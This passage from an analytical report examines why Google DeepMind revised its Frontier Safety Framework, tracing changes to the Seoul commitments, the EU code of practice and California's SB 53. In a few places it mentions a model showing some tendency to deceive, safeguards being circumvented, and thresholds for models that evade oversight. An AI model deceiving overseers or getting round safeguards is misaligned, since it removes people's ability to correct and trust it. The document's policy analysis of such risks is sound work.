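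Some of version 2.0's contents also fit the Seoul commitments, under which companies had to explain how they would choose safeguards, set out what they would do when a model crossed a threshold, assign responsibilities and share information with governments. Version 1.0 left most of this open. Version 2.0 matched security levels to CCLs, laid out an approval procedure, named councils and stated an aim to notify governments of serious risks.

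However, Google had planned much of this in May 2024 and aimed to implement the first version fully by early 2025. Its target date and the summit therefore fell in the same few weeks, and there is no way to separate their effects.

The summit does not explain why some clauses became looser. In Seoul, companies promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks within their thresholds. The looser wording on pauses and the condition about other developers moved version 2.0 further from that promise.

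### The European code and version 3.0

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Google has signed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) set out the code's safety duties on 10 July 2025, 74 days before version 3.0 of the framework.

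Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the duties that concern a company's framework:

- **Confirmation:** the company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model the rules cover, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.
- **Assessment:** it must assess the framework every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance, has become seriously inadequate.
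- **Explanation:** every update must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date.
- **Notification:** the EU's AI Office must get unredacted access to the framework and to each update within five business days of confirmation.

Version 3.0 has several passages that resemble this code and were not in version 2.0, which is good evidence that Google DeepMind worked from the code. Google DeepMind wrote that it would act early if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence had been "materially undermined", which is almost exactly the code's test. It also took up the code's concern with safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Its assessment process, like the code's, had steps for identification, analysis and acceptance, and did not repeat earlier assessments that were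 still appropriate. Version 3.0 also used the EU's legal term "systemic risk".

The code also helps explain the harmful manipulation threshold, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Version 2.0 already covered the first three in some form, and version 3.0 added the fourth. Since the laboratory had been developing manipulation tests since 2023, the code probably influenced when it adopted a threshold more than whether it was interested in the subject. The Gemini 4 Argon report uses the same four risks as its domains, which explains why it has a "loss of control" heading that version 3.1 lacks.

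Google also dropped its condition about other developers in version 3.0. The cause is plausibly legal, since a company that has signed a code can hardly make its compliance depend on whether its rivals comply.

Google's allowance for competitors' models only partly follows the code. A signatory need not apply the code's security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Google's allowance also covers safeguards on released models and comparisons with publicly available models whose weights are secret.

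The code also does not explain why Google removed the names of its councils. Signatories must describe how they allocate responsibility for severe risks, which is a reason to add such details. Version 3.0 had no changelog giving reasons. Google explained its main additions in a blog post but did not mention the changes that loosened the rules.

### California's law and version 3.1

California enacted Senate Bill 53 a week after version 3.0 came out. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, covers the text as amended on 5 September, so Google could have read a late draft before it finished version 3.0. But it would have had only 17 days to make changes. The law took effect on 1 January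 2026 and is more likely to have influenced version 3.1.

According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the strictest duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Google easily exceeds the revenue threshold. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and "a justification for that modification".

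Several changes in version 3.1 correspond to duties in the two sets of rules:

| Legal duty | Source | Change in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers not working for a state | EU code | Security level 2+, described in the change log as protection against both |
| Explain changes in a log | EU code | First log of changes |
| Describe how the company allocates responsibility for risks | EU code | Governance section on responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" |
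| Describe internal governance practices that ensure the rules are carried out | SB 53 | The same section |
| Manage risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | SB 53 | Periodic assessments for models at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, covering high-risk internal use |
| Review the framework every year and update it as appropriate | SB 53 | Promise of a yearly update becomes a promise of a yearly review |

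The match is particularly close on governance, where the phrase "across all levels of the organization" is almost identical to one in the code's chapter on responsibility. The new section is less puzzling if Google wrote it mainly to meet a legal requirement, since a general sentence might do that without telling the public who can block a release.

The last row shows that a new law can weaken a company's policy as well as strengthen it. Google promised more in version 3.0 than California would require, then lowered the promise to the legal minimum in version 3.1.

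Other evidence supports a legal explanation. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 in version 3.1, so its drafters knew how a competitor had responded to the law. Google also had no separate compliance document like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so it had to meet its legal duties through the framework itself. METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, also opens with a risk management process that includes a step for identifying risks. Google could have arrived at a similar structure just by working through the same rules.

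The laws explain the contents of version 3.1 better than its date. It came out in April, 106 days after SB 53 took effect and 107 days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. No deadline fell in that month, though a company preparing for European enforcement might well revise its framework a few months ahead. The idea of guarding against insiders also predates both laws, since Google had agreed in Seoul to invest in such protection.

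#### How well Google explained the changes

If version 3.1 was a material modification under SB 53, Google had to publish a justification by 17 May 2026. On the day of release, Google wrote in its note on the earlier blog post that TCLs would help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". The change log gives the purpose of level 2+ but no reason for any other change. Google did not explain publicly why it merged misalignment with ML R&D or why it exempted some low-risk releases from full testing.

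This may satisfy California law, since the section doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be. It is harder to reconcile with the European duty to explain how and why the framework changed. Google may have given fuller reasons to the AI Office, which is entitled to an unredacted copy. If Google confirmed version 3.1 on the day of publication, that copy was due by 24 April 2026. It could settle whether a reorganization played any part, but outsiders cannot see it.

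### Rivals, test results and scheduled reviews

Google evidently followed other companies' policies, because it updated its list of them in every version after the first. But imitation explains little of what it changed. When METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only Google's and NVIDIA's listed manipulation among the main risks they covered, so Google was not copying Anthropic or OpenAI, its closest rivals, when it added its manipulation threshold. Competitors may have influenced the TCLs, since OpenAI and Microsoft already used several tiers of risk. SB 53 also mentions tiered thresholds, however, and Google has not said where the idea came from.

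Test results probably shaped some definitions. Google rewrote the CBRN threshold the month after it had left open whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it. Google may have learned from its experience with Deep Think that the old definition exaggerated the danger, or managers may have found that definition inconvenient. The public evidence fits both explanations, and either could account for the revision without a reorganization.

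The link with testing is more speculative for version 3.1. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the CCL. If models kept doing this, staff would have had a practical reason to want the new rule that lets them move the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had also shown some tendency to deceive without being good at evading oversight, and version 3.1 deals with a model's capabilities and its tendencies separately. Google gave neither result as a reason for the revision.

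The company's promises of regular review explain why it revised the framework, but not when. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, it promised only to review the framework "periodically". Version 3.0 set a limit of one year, which made the next update due by 22 September 2026, and version 3.1 came out 158 days before that. Under the current promise, the next review is due by 17 April 2027, so a new version around then would be weak evidence that the 2026 reorganizations had any effect.

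### Revisions that come before a reorganization

A revision could also prepare for a reorganization that managers are already planning. Version 3.1 came out 110 days before Hassabis stepped aside, and some authority had probably passed to Kavukcuoglu by then. Removing the councils' names would have made such a reorganization easier.

The dates fit either order, revision first or reorganization first, about equally well. Three of the four versions came out 110 to 153 days before a reorganization, and three came out 29 to 110 days after one. When a company revises a document every seven to nine months and reorganizes almost as often, the dates can easily be read as supporting either order.

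The timing of the most suggestive edit also counts against the idea. Google removed the council names in version 3.0, 317 days before Hassabis stepped aside and almost a year before the AI responsibility team moved. If the edit was preparation, someone must have expected such changes that far ahead, but no leaked document or staff account from 2026 mentions such a plan. A lawyer might remove the names just to avoid revising the document every time a committee changed.

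The edit and the later reorganizations could still have a common cause, without one having led to the other. Google may have wanted one set of rules and one chain of command for the whole company, partly because the new laws apply to developers as companies. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that both changes are consistent with that aim.

### The verdict on each version

The table applies the standards of sequence, textual trace and direct evidence to each version.

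| Version | Sequence | Trace | Direct evidence | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes, 29 days | None | None; the work had begun by October 2023 | Work under way since 2023, similar policies at rival companies and probably the Seoul summit |
| 2.0 | Yes, 110 days | None that is clear | None | Google's list of future work, with a deadline set by the Paris summit |
| 3.0 | Yes, 103 days | None that is clear | None | The EU code, along with planned work and test results |
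| 3.1 | Only with a window of 310 days or more | None that is clear | None | The EU code and SB 53, probably with experience from testing |

The evidence against a reorganization as the cause is strongest for version 1.0, because its drafters had begun work before the reorganization that supposedly prompted it. For version 3.0, there is unusually good evidence for a different cause, the EU code. The code easily meets the second standard because its phrases appear in Google's text, but it does not meet the third because Google has not publicly named it as a reason for the revision. The legal explanation for version 3.1 is nearly as strong.

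Version 2.0 is less certain because it was the first version to name the AGI Safety Council, which might have been new. Even if it was new, the council would have nothing to do with the transfer of the Gemini app team, the only shift that makes version 2.0 a match in the calculation.

No summit, law or published test result explains several of the changes that loosened the framework's rules, including the removal of fixed testing intervals in version 2.0 and the exemption for low-risk releases in version 3.1. If a reorganization did influence the framework, it most likely influenced these changes, but finding out would take an account from someone involved in the drafting.
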